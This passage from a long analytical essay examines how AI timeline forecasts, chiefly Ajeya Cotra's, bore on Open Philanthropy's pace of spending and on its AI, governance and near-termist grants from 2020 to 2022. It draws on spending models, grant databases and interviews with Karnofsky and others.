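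The first median comes from Cotra's report. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, and Karnofsky later gave a date of about 2031. A year's difference matters much more when the date is close. Moving the median from 30 years away to 29 raises the best share to spend by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while moving it from six years away to five raises it by two points.

Even at the best pace, a lot of money can go to waste. If a funder with a 30-year median earns 5 percent a year and spends 2.3 percent, its fund will more than double in 30 years. If AI arrives then, all of that money is worthless. The funder accepts this risk because AI is as likely to arrive after that date as before it, and the funder would need the money in those later years.

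A constant yearly chance does not fit Cotra's forecast very well. A chance of 2.3 percent a year adds up to 31 percent by 2036, but Cotra gave 12 to 15 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2055 and 70 to 80 percent by 2100. She gave these figures in January 2021 in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy funds. When the yearly chance varies, the best share to spend is one divided by the expected number of years left, including the current one. Joining Cotra's figures with straight lines gives about 45 expected years, counting only those before 2100, so the best share is at most 2.2 percent. For a date this distant, assuming a constant chance makes little difference to the best share.

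### What the example leaves out

The example treats each year's grants as separate, but research builds on earlier research. A scientist trained with a 2021 grant may still be doing useful work in 2035, and her results may make other people's work easier. This favours spending sooner than the formula implies. But AI methods change, and some of today's work will be out of date by the time it matters, which favours waiting.

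The formula also assumes that a funder can always use a bigger budget. Open Philanthropy had about 45 staff at the time of the interview, and only three or four had thought much about timelines. In her question session on the Effective Altruism Forum that February, Cotra explained that the foundation's grantmakers avoided assessing many early-career applicants individually, because each assessment took a lot of work and led to a small grant. They preferred to fund an experienced researcher who could train several others. A field can grow quickly this way, but only once it has experienced researchers, and a large budget in one year cannot replace ten years of steady growth.

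The best pace of spending also depends on other donors. If they start giving generously once AI looks close, a dollar saved until then will do less good, so a funder that takes the problem seriously early should spend more before they do. If other donors are already paying for the best work, the funder has less reason to spend quickly.

Early dates may also deserve more weight than their probability alone would justify. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each grant will make up a larger part of the total effort. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* challenges this view by comparing scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated at different dates, from 2027 to 2045. In later scenarios, governments and companies have had time to get used to AI, and progress after the automation of research is probably slower. If institutions are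 more capable and have longer to react, a grant that prepares them could do more good than one made in a rush.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the best opportunities for AI funding would probably come five to ten years before transformative AI, so she did not expect the best pace to be a constant share of the foundation's money. Earlier than that, funders know less about what AI will look like, there are fewer people to fund, and later events may wipe out the effects of their work. Later than that, other funders may have put so much money into the field that the foundation's would matter less.

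On this view, a change in the arrival date can affect spending far more than in the worked example. If AI arrives in 2050, the years of heaviest spending are 2040 to 2045, and a foundation in 2021 has about two decades to prepare. If AI arrives in 2031, those years are 2021 to 2026, so the foundation should already be spending as much as it usefully can.

### The price of the last dollar

The foundation's own work on the pace of spending began with a comparison Karnofsky had used in 2016, between a grant and the last dollar the foundation would spend. Cotra explained in the interview that if the foundation knew how much good its last dollar would do, then each year it could fund everything that would do more good per dollar and save the rest of its money.

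To plan a budget this way, the foundation needed to estimate how much good the last dollar would do and how many better opportunities would come up each year. Cotra said longtermist staff were working almost entirely on the value of the last dollar and were doing little to model spending over time. They were finding far fewer grants than they wanted, and expected to fund nearly every grant that would do more good than the last dollar.

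The near-termist side already had a lower limit on how much good its last dollar would do. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, could absorb more than all of Open Philanthropy's money without becoming much less effective, because so many people live at about the same level of poverty. Cotra wanted an equivalent for the long-run future that was reasonably good, though not necessarily the best, and could absorb an enormous amount of money.

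She looked for it in biosecurity instead of AI because biotechnology is expensive and already employs many scientists whom the foundation could pay to do useful work. AI safety consisted mostly of a few people thinking, and she was unsure whether the field could use the money at all. She chose research to speed up the response to new diseases, so that a vaccine or antiviral drug would start reaching people within a month or a few weeks instead of several months to a year. The money might pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses, quick ways to identify a new virus on the spot, or factories and stockpiles.

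Her estimate followed these steps:

1. Assume that the world will eventually be able to respond this quickly anyway, for example by 2041.
2. Estimate how much sooner the money would make it possible. In her example, this was one year, so the date became 2040.
3. Estimate how much of the existential risk from disease in that one year the faster response would remove. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's future.
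4. Divide the cost by the reduction in risk.

Cotra estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per "world saved". That is the cost of eliminating a 100 percent risk of catastrophe, so nobody would actually spend that sum. At the same rate, $10 billion would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 20,000. Cotra thought this was good value, because she estimated that $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output. She meant the estimate of cost per world saved to be conservative, and the foundation believed that its current grants on AI risk did more good per dollar.

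The result did not change how fast the foundation expected to spend in the near term. If a funder's last dollar would do a lot of good, that is a reason to save, but only if the funder is making many grants that do less good per dollar, and Open Philanthropy was short of grantees. The estimate was more relevant to how the foundation divided money among worldviews, since there would be little point in giving longtermists twice as much money if they could do nothing useful with it. Cotra wanted to know whether longtermists could sensibly spend the foundation's entire fortune if they had to, and the biosecurity estimate suggested that they could.

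By the time of the interview she had begun a second estimate, for AI. It assumed about ten projects, each taking a tenth of the money, instead of one huge project. It was meant as a best guess about what the foundation would actually fund, not a lower limit. She said it was connected to her work on timelines, but gave no cost figure. The expected arrival date matters for an estimate like this because it determines how many years of grants the money has to cover, and therefore how far down the list of opportunities the foundation will get before the money runs out.

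### How timelines entered the foundation's plans

Cotra described the timelines report mainly as help with deciding where money should go. In 2018 and early 2019, the foundation was planning for its years of highest giving and wanted to know which worldviews, and which areas within them, should receive most of the increase. She thought AI timelines were the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect the budget. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that timelines also affected when and how much to spend. She agreed and added that they could influence the choice of tactics within AI, because some kinds of work take longer to produce results.

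Writing the report moved her forecast later. Beforehand, she would have put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 20 or 25 percent, and she ended up at 12 to 15 percent. Several colleagues had also had best guesses above 15 percent. If the foundation had set its pace of spending by her probability for 2036, the report would have been a reason to slow down. But working through the details made transformative AI feel more real to her, and she came away more worried.

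In the question session, someone asked Cotra what she would do with $10 billion from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides how to give it away. She replied that there were not $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to fund at the time. For much the same reasons, Open Philanthropy was not giving away all its money over the next few years. It expected more and better opportunities to appear in the medium term, and Cotra agreed.

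Karnofsky described the same problem in a later episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. He said longtermists had no long list of concrete changes they were confident the world needed, which made it hard to give away money on the scale he eventually hoped to reach. He compared them to a new company that does not yet know what it is trying to do. If it raises a lot of money and hires many people, it will have willing staff but no clear idea of what to ask them to do. He had faced this difficulty at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy.

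The episode was partly about finding useful projects that could absorb hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. 80,000 Hours called these "money pits", which it meant as a compliment. Without them, a funder that suddenly comes to expect AI in ten years instead of 30 may have no good way to spend faster, even though it has good reason to. It can raise its spending limit at once, but building the organisations that will use the money takes years. An earlier expected date is therefore a reason to start building them immediately, even if the first grants are small.

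### The near-termist model

Two of Cotra's colleagues, Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta, did build a model of spending over time, but for near-termist giving. They used the Monte Carlo method, which runs a calculation many times with different plausible values for its uncertain inputs. According to Karnofsky, the main inputs were:

- how quickly opportunities get worse as the foundation spends more within a single year
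- how quickly they get worse over time as the world improves
- how fast other donors increase their giving
- what return the foundation can expect on its investments

Cotra described Favaloro and Gupta's model as a more complex version of one by the economist Philip Trammell, who studies when philanthropists should give and when they should invest. Money grows by some percentage each year, while the opportunities to do good with it shrink by another. When both rates are constant, the best plan is to give away a constant share of the fund. Depending on the inputs, that share might be zero, part of the investment income, or so much that the funder is trying to spend everything as fast as possible. Favaloro and Gupta could also set a deadline for spending all the money. In the worked example, AI's yearly chance of arrival has the same effect as the yearly loss of opportunities in this model.

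The foundation used the model in deciding to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. It also considered advice from GiveWell, which expected to find more cost-effective opportunities in the next few years and preferred its funding to grow gradually instead of jumping to a higher level and staying there.

Karnofsky's review of 2020, which described this model and promised to publish the details, mentioned no counterpart for AI, which is consistent with what Cotra said about the longtermist side. The near-termist staff also had an easier problem. GiveWell had spent more than ten years measuring what health programmes achieve, so the staff could predict reasonably well what their last dollar would buy. Even with a precise arrival date, someone building the same model for AI in 2021 would have had to guess how many good grants there would be in the 2030s, in a field that then had very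 few people.

### A model of spending on AI safety

Researchers outside the foundation tried it the following year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder controlling all the money available for reducing the risk from AGI, about $4 billion. The funder can buy "research", which includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models, or "influence" over how other people develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws, for example. Both build up over time and also wear away. With the best-guess inputs, which were Cook's, the equations for the yearly change in each are:

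change in money = return on investments − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = c × (spending on influence)^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence

Returns diminish quickly because the exponents on spending are small. Doubling a year's research budget produces only about 23 percent more research, and doubling the influence budget produces about 15 percent more influence. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, as the companies a funder knows well lose ground to others. The factor c falls over time because more people compete for influence. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 percent as much influence as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 percent as much.

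In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness grows, the probability that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For each possible year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well. It adds up the results, discounted by 2 percent a year for other disasters that could make the work pointless. The best spending plan is the one with the highest total.

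Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case AGI would have a 25 percent chance of going well if it arrived immediately, compared with 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard one. These are the average shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
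|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(The ranges are there because the paper's text gives more than one figure for those two cases.)

The date matters most when the problem is hard, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder starting on the flat lower part of the curve achieves little until it has bought a lot of research and influence. If AGI is decades away, it can let its money grow and buy them later, but if AGI is eight years away, it has to try to buy them at once. Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should save its money in the hope that AGI arrives later.

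In the medium case, these rates are three to four times those in the worked example for the same dates. Some of the difference comes from features the simple formula lacks, such as research that keeps its value for years and influence that gets more expensive.

Actual spending was much lower than the best rate in either the easy or the medium case. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3 percent of their AI money each year. For Open Philanthropy, they compared about $80 million of spending on AI risk in 2021 with a sixth of the roughly $17.8 billion it had available, assuming that at least this much was meant for AI. The result is close to the 2.3 percent that the worked example gives for a 2050 median. Cotra said that a shortage of grantees held spending down, so the similarity does not show that the foundation chose its pace to fit her median.

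Spending too slowly also does little harm if the date is distant. The model's best plan improves the outcome by 12 to 39 percent over a plan that spends 4 percent every year when the median is 2030, but by only 2 to 12 percent when it is 2050. A funder who believed in 2050 could therefore have spent slowly without losing much, even according to a model that favours faster spending.

### Objections to the model

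The recommended rates depend on about 40 inputs. Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and about some for only that long. One important input was the growth rate of the available money, which he put at 20 percent a year at first and 8.5 percent later. He based this on an estimated $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks after the paper came out. Without his fortune, growth since 2015 would have been about 6 percent a year. Cook and Corlouer had tested growth rates as low as 5 percent and found that the funder should then spend more slowly, but still faster than donors were actually spending.

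They thought the model's biggest weakness was that, apart from some crude adjustments, it leaves out research by other people, such as academics. This matters most if AGI is a long way off, because others would have more time to solve the problem or make the funder's work redundant. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI and that returns diminish at the same rate every year. They recognised that funders had too few staff to assess grants and too few good projects that could grow, so an extra dollar in 2022 might achieve less than the model implies. Cotra and Karnofsky had both described this problem.

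Treating all donors as one funder is another simplification. A real foundation has to guess what other donors will do and how they will react to its grants. If it spends quickly, they may decide they are no longer needed, and total spending may rise by less than the foundation expects.

One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, thought that 2 percent a year was far too high for the risk of disasters unrelated to AI. A lower figure would make waiting safer and reduce the recommended spending rates. The same reader was puzzled by an alternative version of the model, in which the funder builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them up in a final effort that peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. The late peak may be reasonable, because that year comes long before the median in the distributions the model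 uses. With a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060, the most likely single year is around 2027, and most of the probability falls after that.

In November 2022 Cook added a Monte Carlo version that accounted for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, and it produced lower rates. He looked for plans that worked well across the whole range of inputs. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until then and 6 percent afterwards. He warned that these results came from a small number of runs. They also allowed for some last-minute spending after a clear warning that AGI was close, which tends to lower the rates. The best rates were still higher than the rate at which donors were spending, but by a much smaller margin than with the headline figure of up to 35 percent.

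*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gave similar answers using another model, in which the best rate of spending stayed at or below 5 percent a year even when AGI was likely to come soon. Its author said outright that the model was not correct, and thought that short timelines might well justify faster spending. For a median AGI arrival date around 2030, published models put the best rate anywhere from 5 percent a year or less to 35 percent, though they differ less on the direction of the effect than on its size.

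In a follow-up that December, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used his model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken arrival date. A funder that was nearly certain of medium timelines, then became convinced they were short and changed its spending to match, improved its expected outcome by 40 percent. A correction in the opposite direction improved it by 20 percent. With those inputs, planning for a date that is too late reduces the expected outcome by about twice as much as planning for one that is too early.

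## AI grants and AI's place among the causes, 2020–2022

If Cotra's forecast changed where Open Philanthropy's money went, the change should show up in the foundation's grants over the next two years. Its public online database lists each grant's recipient, amount, date and "focus area", the programme it belongs to. Working out how much went to AI in a given year is harder than looking up a single grant, and people who tried came up with very different answers.

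### How much went to AI

Karnofsky and Berger (2022) reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that the foundation had recommended more than $400 million of grants in 2021, including $300 million for GiveWell's charities. Neither their review nor Karnofsky's review of the year before gave a total for AI. The 2021 AI figure in this table is Cook and Corlouer's estimate. The 2022 figure is the sum of the 47 grants in the database dated 2022 and labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It is a minimum, because the foundation can take months to publish a grant.

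| Year | All causes | GiveWell's charities | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over $200 million | $100 million | Not stated |
| 2021 | Over $400 million | $300 million | About $80 million |
| 2022 | About double 2021 (planned) | Not stated | At least $72 million |

In 2020, after GiveWell's $100 million, AI shared the remaining money with biosecurity, criminal justice, farm animal welfare, science and effective altruism. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from different counts, so the small gap between them means little, but they show no sign of a surge in 2022.

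A few large grants can also determine much of a year's total. In 2022, the three largest AI grants made up more than half of the total. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the foundation's average AI safety grant at $1.67 million and its median grant at $257,000.

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the inflation-adjusted yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year but explains only 42 percent of the variation, and if there were no trend, a slope at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. The margin of error on the slope implies that yearly totals typically differed from the line by about $26 million, so a rise of $20 million from one year to the next would not have been unusual, even without a new forecast. Average grant size showed no clear trend, so any growth probably came from making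 more grants.

### Why published totals disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how grants were labelled. The foundation treated AI as part of longtermism and gave many AI grants both labels, but the downloadable database kept only one label per grant, often the broader one. The analyst who fitted the line found 107 AI grants on the website and three in the downloaded file.

This misled at least one careful reader, a commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, which tallies giving by donors in the effective altruism movement. In the downloaded figures for the first part of 2022, the commenter found only $1.8 million of AI grants from Open Philanthropy, against $20 million from the FTX Future Fund, a new foundation financed by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The commenter concluded that the Future Fund was giving ten times as much. The tally's compiler replied that the file listed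 a single grant of over $13 million under the longtermist label rather than as AI. Open Philanthropy's AI grants dated January to June 2022 in fact come to about $42 million, roughly twice the Future Fund's total.

Other differences come from what counts as AI safety. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) counts only funding for technical work, which peaked in 2022, and so leaves out the think tanks and most of the forecasting. Many grants also paid for several things. When Luke Muehlhauser listed the foundation's governance grants in 2020, he had to guess what share of each one supported governance, and his guess for the 2017 grant to OpenAI was between 35 and 90 percent.

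The total for AI grants depends most on whether it includes money for recruiting people. The foundation had a separate focus area for building up the effective altruism community with longtermist aims, which it later renamed "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Grants under that label also came to at least $72 million in 2022, so including them doubles the year's total to about $145 million. Some of this money went to work close to AI safety, such as $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, but some went to things much further from it, such as $8.9 million for a shared office in Harvard Square. There is no exact way to work out how much of the funding for a student group or a summer camp should count as AI spending.

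Yearly totals are also hard to compare because of how grants are dated. The foundation described its grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as the largest AI recommendation of 2018, but Muehlhauser listed it under 2019. A grant that covers several years usually counts in full in the year the foundation makes it. For example, the 2022 class of AI Fellows cost $1.84 million and supported 11 researchers for five years. GiveWell's $300 million for 2021 was a commitment, and Karnofsky and Berger wrote in May 2022 that any money still left would go to GiveWell's future recommendations.

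### What the AI money paid for

Sorting the 2022 AI grants by their titles gives a rough idea of the foundation's priorities that year.

| Area | Total in 2022 | Largest grants |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $37.7 million | Alignment projects using deep learning, $14.5 million; Redwood Research, $10.7 million; Center for AI Safety, $5.2 million |
| Forecasting and trends | $15.6 million | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), $13.3 million; Epoch, $2.0 million |
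| Governance | $11.2 million | Center for a New American Security, $4.8 million; Rethink Priorities, $2.7 million; Wilson Center, $2.0 million |
| Recruiting and training | $7.7 million | Alignment scholars programme, $5.1 million in four grants; AI Fellowship, $1.8 million |

A few of these grants could fit in other categories. The Wilson Center's grant paid for training in AI policy, and the Center for AI Safety did advocacy and recruiting as well as research.

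### Governance

Open Philanthropy published *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* in December 2020, three months after Cotra posted her report. In it, Muehlhauser explained how the foundation chose its governance grants. He defined governance as the laws, policies, norms and institutions, including those of companies, that will affect how people develop and use AI.

Muehlhauser began with an example from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of the dangers of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke up, and the researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. That year the senators introduced a bill to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser wanted to show that governing a technology well can greatly reduce its danger, though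 he did not think the risks of AI resembled those of stray warheads.

The difficulty in AI was knowing what to ask for. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might move development to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because the funder doesn't know whether the effect of success is positive or negative. He gave an example of what it does to the value of a $1 million grant:

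- If the grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.
- If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is only half as good value for money as the first. Muehlhauser found this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, including technical AI research.

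A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive does little to show which goals are worth pursuing. A funder can use it to estimate how long a law has to take effect, but not whether the law will help. To address this uncertainty, Muehlhauser funded research into which goals to pursue, along with the few goals he already thought were good, such as better methods for making sure that an advanced system is safe. He also funded people who might become useful in the field, and advice for governments and companies. Recipients did not have to care about transformative AI, as long as their work had a decent chance of making it go better.

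Muehlhauser cited Cotra once, for the wording of his definition of transformative AI. He wrote that very high-stakes AI systems would come into use "in the coming decades", but gave no probabilities and did not use her forecast to justify any grant. He was writing soon after the report, for readers who wanted to know the foundation's reasons, so this is fairly good evidence that the forecast was not central to the foundation's governance grants at the time, but weaker evidence about private discussions.

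Muehlhauser said spending in the area varied so much from year to year because it depended on how much time staff could give it and "especially on which opportunities happen to be available". His list contains 37 grants since 2015 that at least partly supported governance. Seventeen date from 2020, compared with two from 2019 and seven from 2018, and 14 of those 17 went almost entirely to governance. Cotra also posted her report in 2020, but some of that year's grants may have come before it, and Muehlhauser did not link the grants to the report.

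Think tanks and research centres continued to receive money afterwards. Karnofsky and Berger named CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, among the main recipients in 2021. Open Philanthropy's database also lists a grant of about $2.5 million to GovAI to build up the field.

### Technical research

The focus of technical grants changed over these years. In 2020 Karnofsky singled out several grants for research on adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input that would otherwise make it fail. The largest AI grant of 2022 was $14.5 million for projects that used deep learning systems to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Redwood Research received a major grant for alignment research in 2021 and another $10.7 million in 2022. The foundation also gave $1.4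 million towards a computing cluster for safety researchers.

Some of the smaller grants were for work on language models, the kind of AI that later powered chatbots. Northeastern University received about $560,000 to study how large language models work inside. Three other 2022 grants with "language model" in their titles brought the total to about $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy also continued to fund work on adversarial robustness, giving Carnegie Mellon University about $340,000 that year for work on adversarial examples.

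This is roughly what a funder who accepted Cotra's forecast would do. Cotra assumed that people could build transformative AI with the methods of 2020 and far more computation. If so, experiments on existing deep learning systems are likely to remain useful, and researchers have less reason to wait for an unknown successor. But a funder could reach the same conclusion by looking at the systems themselves, without any view about 2050. Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions for the Center for AI Safety mention research, field-building and advocacy, but give no reason why the foundation wanted more of that work then.

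### Recruiting and training

The foundation's best-established training programme for AI researchers did not grow over these years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the foundation committed about $2.3 million to each of the 2019 and 2020 fellowship classes, then $1.0 million in 2021 and $1.84 million in 2022. Doctorates are a better investment if transformative AI is decades away, and a date within ten years favours people who can start work immediately, but the amounts do not follow either pattern.

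A newer programme for alignment scholars, now usually called MATS, grew quickly. It trains newcomers to alignment research, and the foundation gave it $1.0 million in April 2022. In October and November the foundation made three more grants, to three different organisations, totalling $4.0 million and including money to run the programme in London. The programme fitted the grantmakers' preference for experienced researchers who could train others.

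The foundation also opened up to early-career applicants, whom its grantmakers had avoided assessing one by one. By May 2022 individuals could apply directly for several kinds of support:

- early-career funding and the Century Fellowship, for people who wanted to improve the long-term future
- money for academics to develop courses on related topics
- fellowships for organisers of university student groups

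Karnofsky and Berger said these open calls might turn up good opportunities that staff would not find through their own searches and contacts. The organiser fellowship alone cost $3.1 million in 2022. Staff also surveyed hundreds of people doing or interested in longtermist work about what had helped them get involved. A funder short of grantees would want to recruit people under almost any plausible timeline, so we can't infer from these programmes which timeline Open Philanthropy believed.

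### Forecasting

More than a fifth of the 2022 AI money funded research on trends in AI and computing. MIT received the largest share, $13.3 million, to study the trends and impacts of AI and computing. Epoch received $1.96 million to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, according to the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. AI Impacts, whose work on the cost of brain-scale computing Muehlhauser had used in 2016, received about $365,000.

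The grants to MIT and Epoch are the ones most plausibly linked to Cotra's report. She had spent relatively little time on trends in chip prices, algorithms and training budgets, and both groups studied such trends. Open Philanthropy had just built a model with weak inputs, so it would have had good reason to pay for better ones.

But the foundation did not give that reason in the grant descriptions. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* says only that the group works on strategic questions about advanced AI, and that the grant follows earlier support and falls within the AI focus area. The Epoch description is equally short. Neither mentions Cotra, although descriptions this brief would probably leave her out even if her report had inspired the grants.

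The foundation's interest in forecasting also began before the report. The foundation first funded AI Impacts in 2016, and Muehlhauser listed a 2020 MIT grant as governance work because he wanted research on how AI might develop to guide the choice of policies. The report may have increased this interest.

### Two portfolios

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky and divided its grantmaking between them. Karnofsky took charge of longtermism, including AI and biosecurity. Berger took charge of "global health and wellbeing", the new name for most of what the foundation had called near-termist giving, from malaria nets to farm animal welfare.

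Karnofsky had already said that the foundation wanted to replace the term "near-termist". He thought the main thing distinguishing these grants was a preference for strong evidence, results people could verify within their lifetimes, and the chance to learn and change course, rather than a view about timelines.

Because the portfolios were separate, a forecast of earlier transformative AI could easily change Karnofsky's choices among longtermist grants, but it would affect Berger's budget only if the leadership or the funders changed the division between the two. If the portfolios had competed grant by grant for the same money, such a forecast might have taken money directly from malaria nets. The 2018 plan had already provisionally set aside at least half of the foundation's capital for longtermism.

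Most of the new money in 2021 went to Berger's side. The foundation's near-termist spending model had helped it settle on giving $100 million on GiveWell's recommendations in 2020, and late in 2021 it announced that it would give $300 million. Karnofsky and Berger listed some of the first grants, including $27 million for mosquito nets in two Nigerian states and $5 million to help introduce a malaria vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. The $300 million was nearly four times Cook and Corlouer's estimate of AI spending that year.

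Berger was also adding causes to his portfolio. In 2021 the foundation launched programmes on South Asian air quality and global aid policy, and it planned to launch three more in global health and wellbeing in 2022. It set aside $150 million for a competition among grantmaking programmes at other foundations, about twice the total recorded in the database for AI in 2022. The foundation was not yet concentrating its spending on AI, however important its leadership thought AI was.

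### The case for the most important century

At the same time, Karnofsky was making an ambitious case for AI as a cause. His *Most Important Century* essays drew on much of the foundation's research, and Cotra contributed a guest post on why AI built with deep learning might be hard to align. Karnofsky gave a shorter version of the argument in an October 2021 podcast interview with the journalist Ezra Klein (The New York Times, *Transcript*, 2021).

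The argument has three steps. The long-run future could be radically unlike the present, perhaps with a civilisation spread across the galaxy or conscious minds running on computers. The right kind of AI could bring about such a future within decades by speeding up science and technology. Such AI is more likely than not to arrive this century.

The second step depends on a theory of economic growth. For much of history, more resources allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources, so growth accelerated. This feedback loop ended about two centuries ago, when richer societies stopped having more children. An AI that could do scientific research would restart it, because an economy could use its extra resources to build more computers, run more AI researchers on them and get more ideas.

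Many people find the conclusion too strange to believe, as Karnofsky did for years. He replied that the present is already strange. If the economy kept growing at 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, which would require more than one economy the size of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Growth therefore can't continue at today's rate forever, and people alive now are living through a very unusual period even if transformative AI never comes.

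Klein questioned whether more ideas would be enough, since new drugs still need slow human trials. Karnofsky accepted that trials might remain a bottleneck, but thought a huge number of AI researchers could supply many more good candidates to test. He added that if the new wealth could not be turned into benefits for people, the acceleration would still matter enormously, and would be bad news.

The third step uses the timeline estimate. Karnofsky told Klein that the great obstacle to longtermist work is that hardly anyone can predict what will matter in a billion years. If transformative AI is likely this century, a funder needs to predict only the next few decades, during which people may determine the course of a much longer future. This reasoning answers a common objection to longtermism and also raises AI above other longtermist causes. When Klein asked what would follow if such AI proved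 impossible, Karnofsky said he would expect a much more normal future, possibly one of stagnation. Climate change and pandemics would then be among the most important remaining concerns.

The ranking depends heavily on how likely transformative AI is this century, but the argument doesn't need a precise date. Even odds by 2045 and even odds by 2080 both make transformative AI more likely than not this century. This fits how Karnofsky used Cotra's report, which was to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Not needing a precise date also means the argument could rank AI first among the causes without indicating how much to spend on it in 2022.

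Klein quoted the 2018 plan to give longtermism at least half of the capital and asked Karnofsky what had persuaded him. Karnofsky cited the idea of the most important century and the years his team had spent looking for weak points in it. He did not mention Cotra's report, and the only foundation report he named was about explosive economic growth. His answer shows that beliefs about AI helped raise longtermism's standing, but the plan Klein quoted came before Cotra's report.

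Karnofsky also told Klein that Open Philanthropy would never be exclusively longtermist, and that even a very important possibility should not become the only thing a person thinks about. Ranking AI first did not by itself give Open Philanthropy projects to fund. Asked what listeners could do to help, Karnofsky said he wished he had a better answer. Most ideas for improving the most important century could turn out to be very good or very bad, the same sign uncertainty Muehlhauser had raised. Karnofsky was confident in only a few kinds of work, chiefly alignment research and finding more people who would take the situation seriously.

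### What drove the growth

In 2016 the foundation expected to give a little over 1 percent of its funders' fortune of more than $9 billion. In 2021 it gave a little over 2 percent of the $17.8 billion that Cook and Corlouer thought was available. On these rough figures, giving quadrupled, about half because the fortune doubled and the rest because the foundation gave a larger share of it.

The faster pace is not evidence that AI timelines drove spending, though. Between 2020 and 2021 the foundation's stated total rose from over $200 million to over $400 million, and GiveWell's allocation rose by $200 million. The GiveWell increase is enough to account for the difference between the two totals, and a forecast about transformative AI is an unlikely reason to give more to GiveWell's causes, such as mosquito nets. Both totals are lower limits, so spending on AI and other programmes may also have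 grown.

More staff made larger budgets possible. The foundation had about 45 people at the start of 2021 and hired another 27 full-time by May 2022. It planned to hire more than 30 in 2022 and over 100 within four years. Given Muehlhauser's remark about staff time, hiring is a credible cause of the growth in governance grants. It is a less convincing explanation for technical research grants, because Daniel Dewey, who had been the programme officer for AI risk, had left by May 2021.

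The supply of good grantees probably mattered more. Cotra, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had all said that a shortage of them limited their spending, and they said so before most of these grants, when they had no need to explain the growth away. MATS received money quickly once it had something to expand, and the foundation paid the startup costs of AI Safety Hub in 2022. However, funders help to create their own grantees, so the increase in groups could partly be a result of earlier decisions to take AI seriously.

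The foundation's clearest statement linking the report to its grants is in Karnofsky's review of 2020, which describes Cotra's report and the others on transformative AI as "relevant to our future funding priorities". This is a reason to expect some influence, but it doesn't identify a grant or a budget that changed. The grants to Redwood and Epoch came after the report, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the report led to them.

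Writing the report moved Cotra's own forecast later, which also makes it harder to argue that the report increased spending by moving forecasts earlier. The report could still have increased spending by making transformative AI seem more real to her colleagues, as it did to her, or by persuading people who had doubted that it would come this century.

GPT-3 is another possible cause. OpenAI published the language model in mid-2020, a few months before Cotra posted her report, and it showed that a bigger network trained on more text could do things its predecessors could not. That could have made researchers want to study language models and made a funder more willing to pay them. Cotra also used GPT-3 as evidence, so its influence is hard to separate from the report's. A grantmaker who approved a language model project in 2022 might have been convinced by the forecast or by trying the model.

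## Shorter timelines and a higher funding bar, 2022–2024

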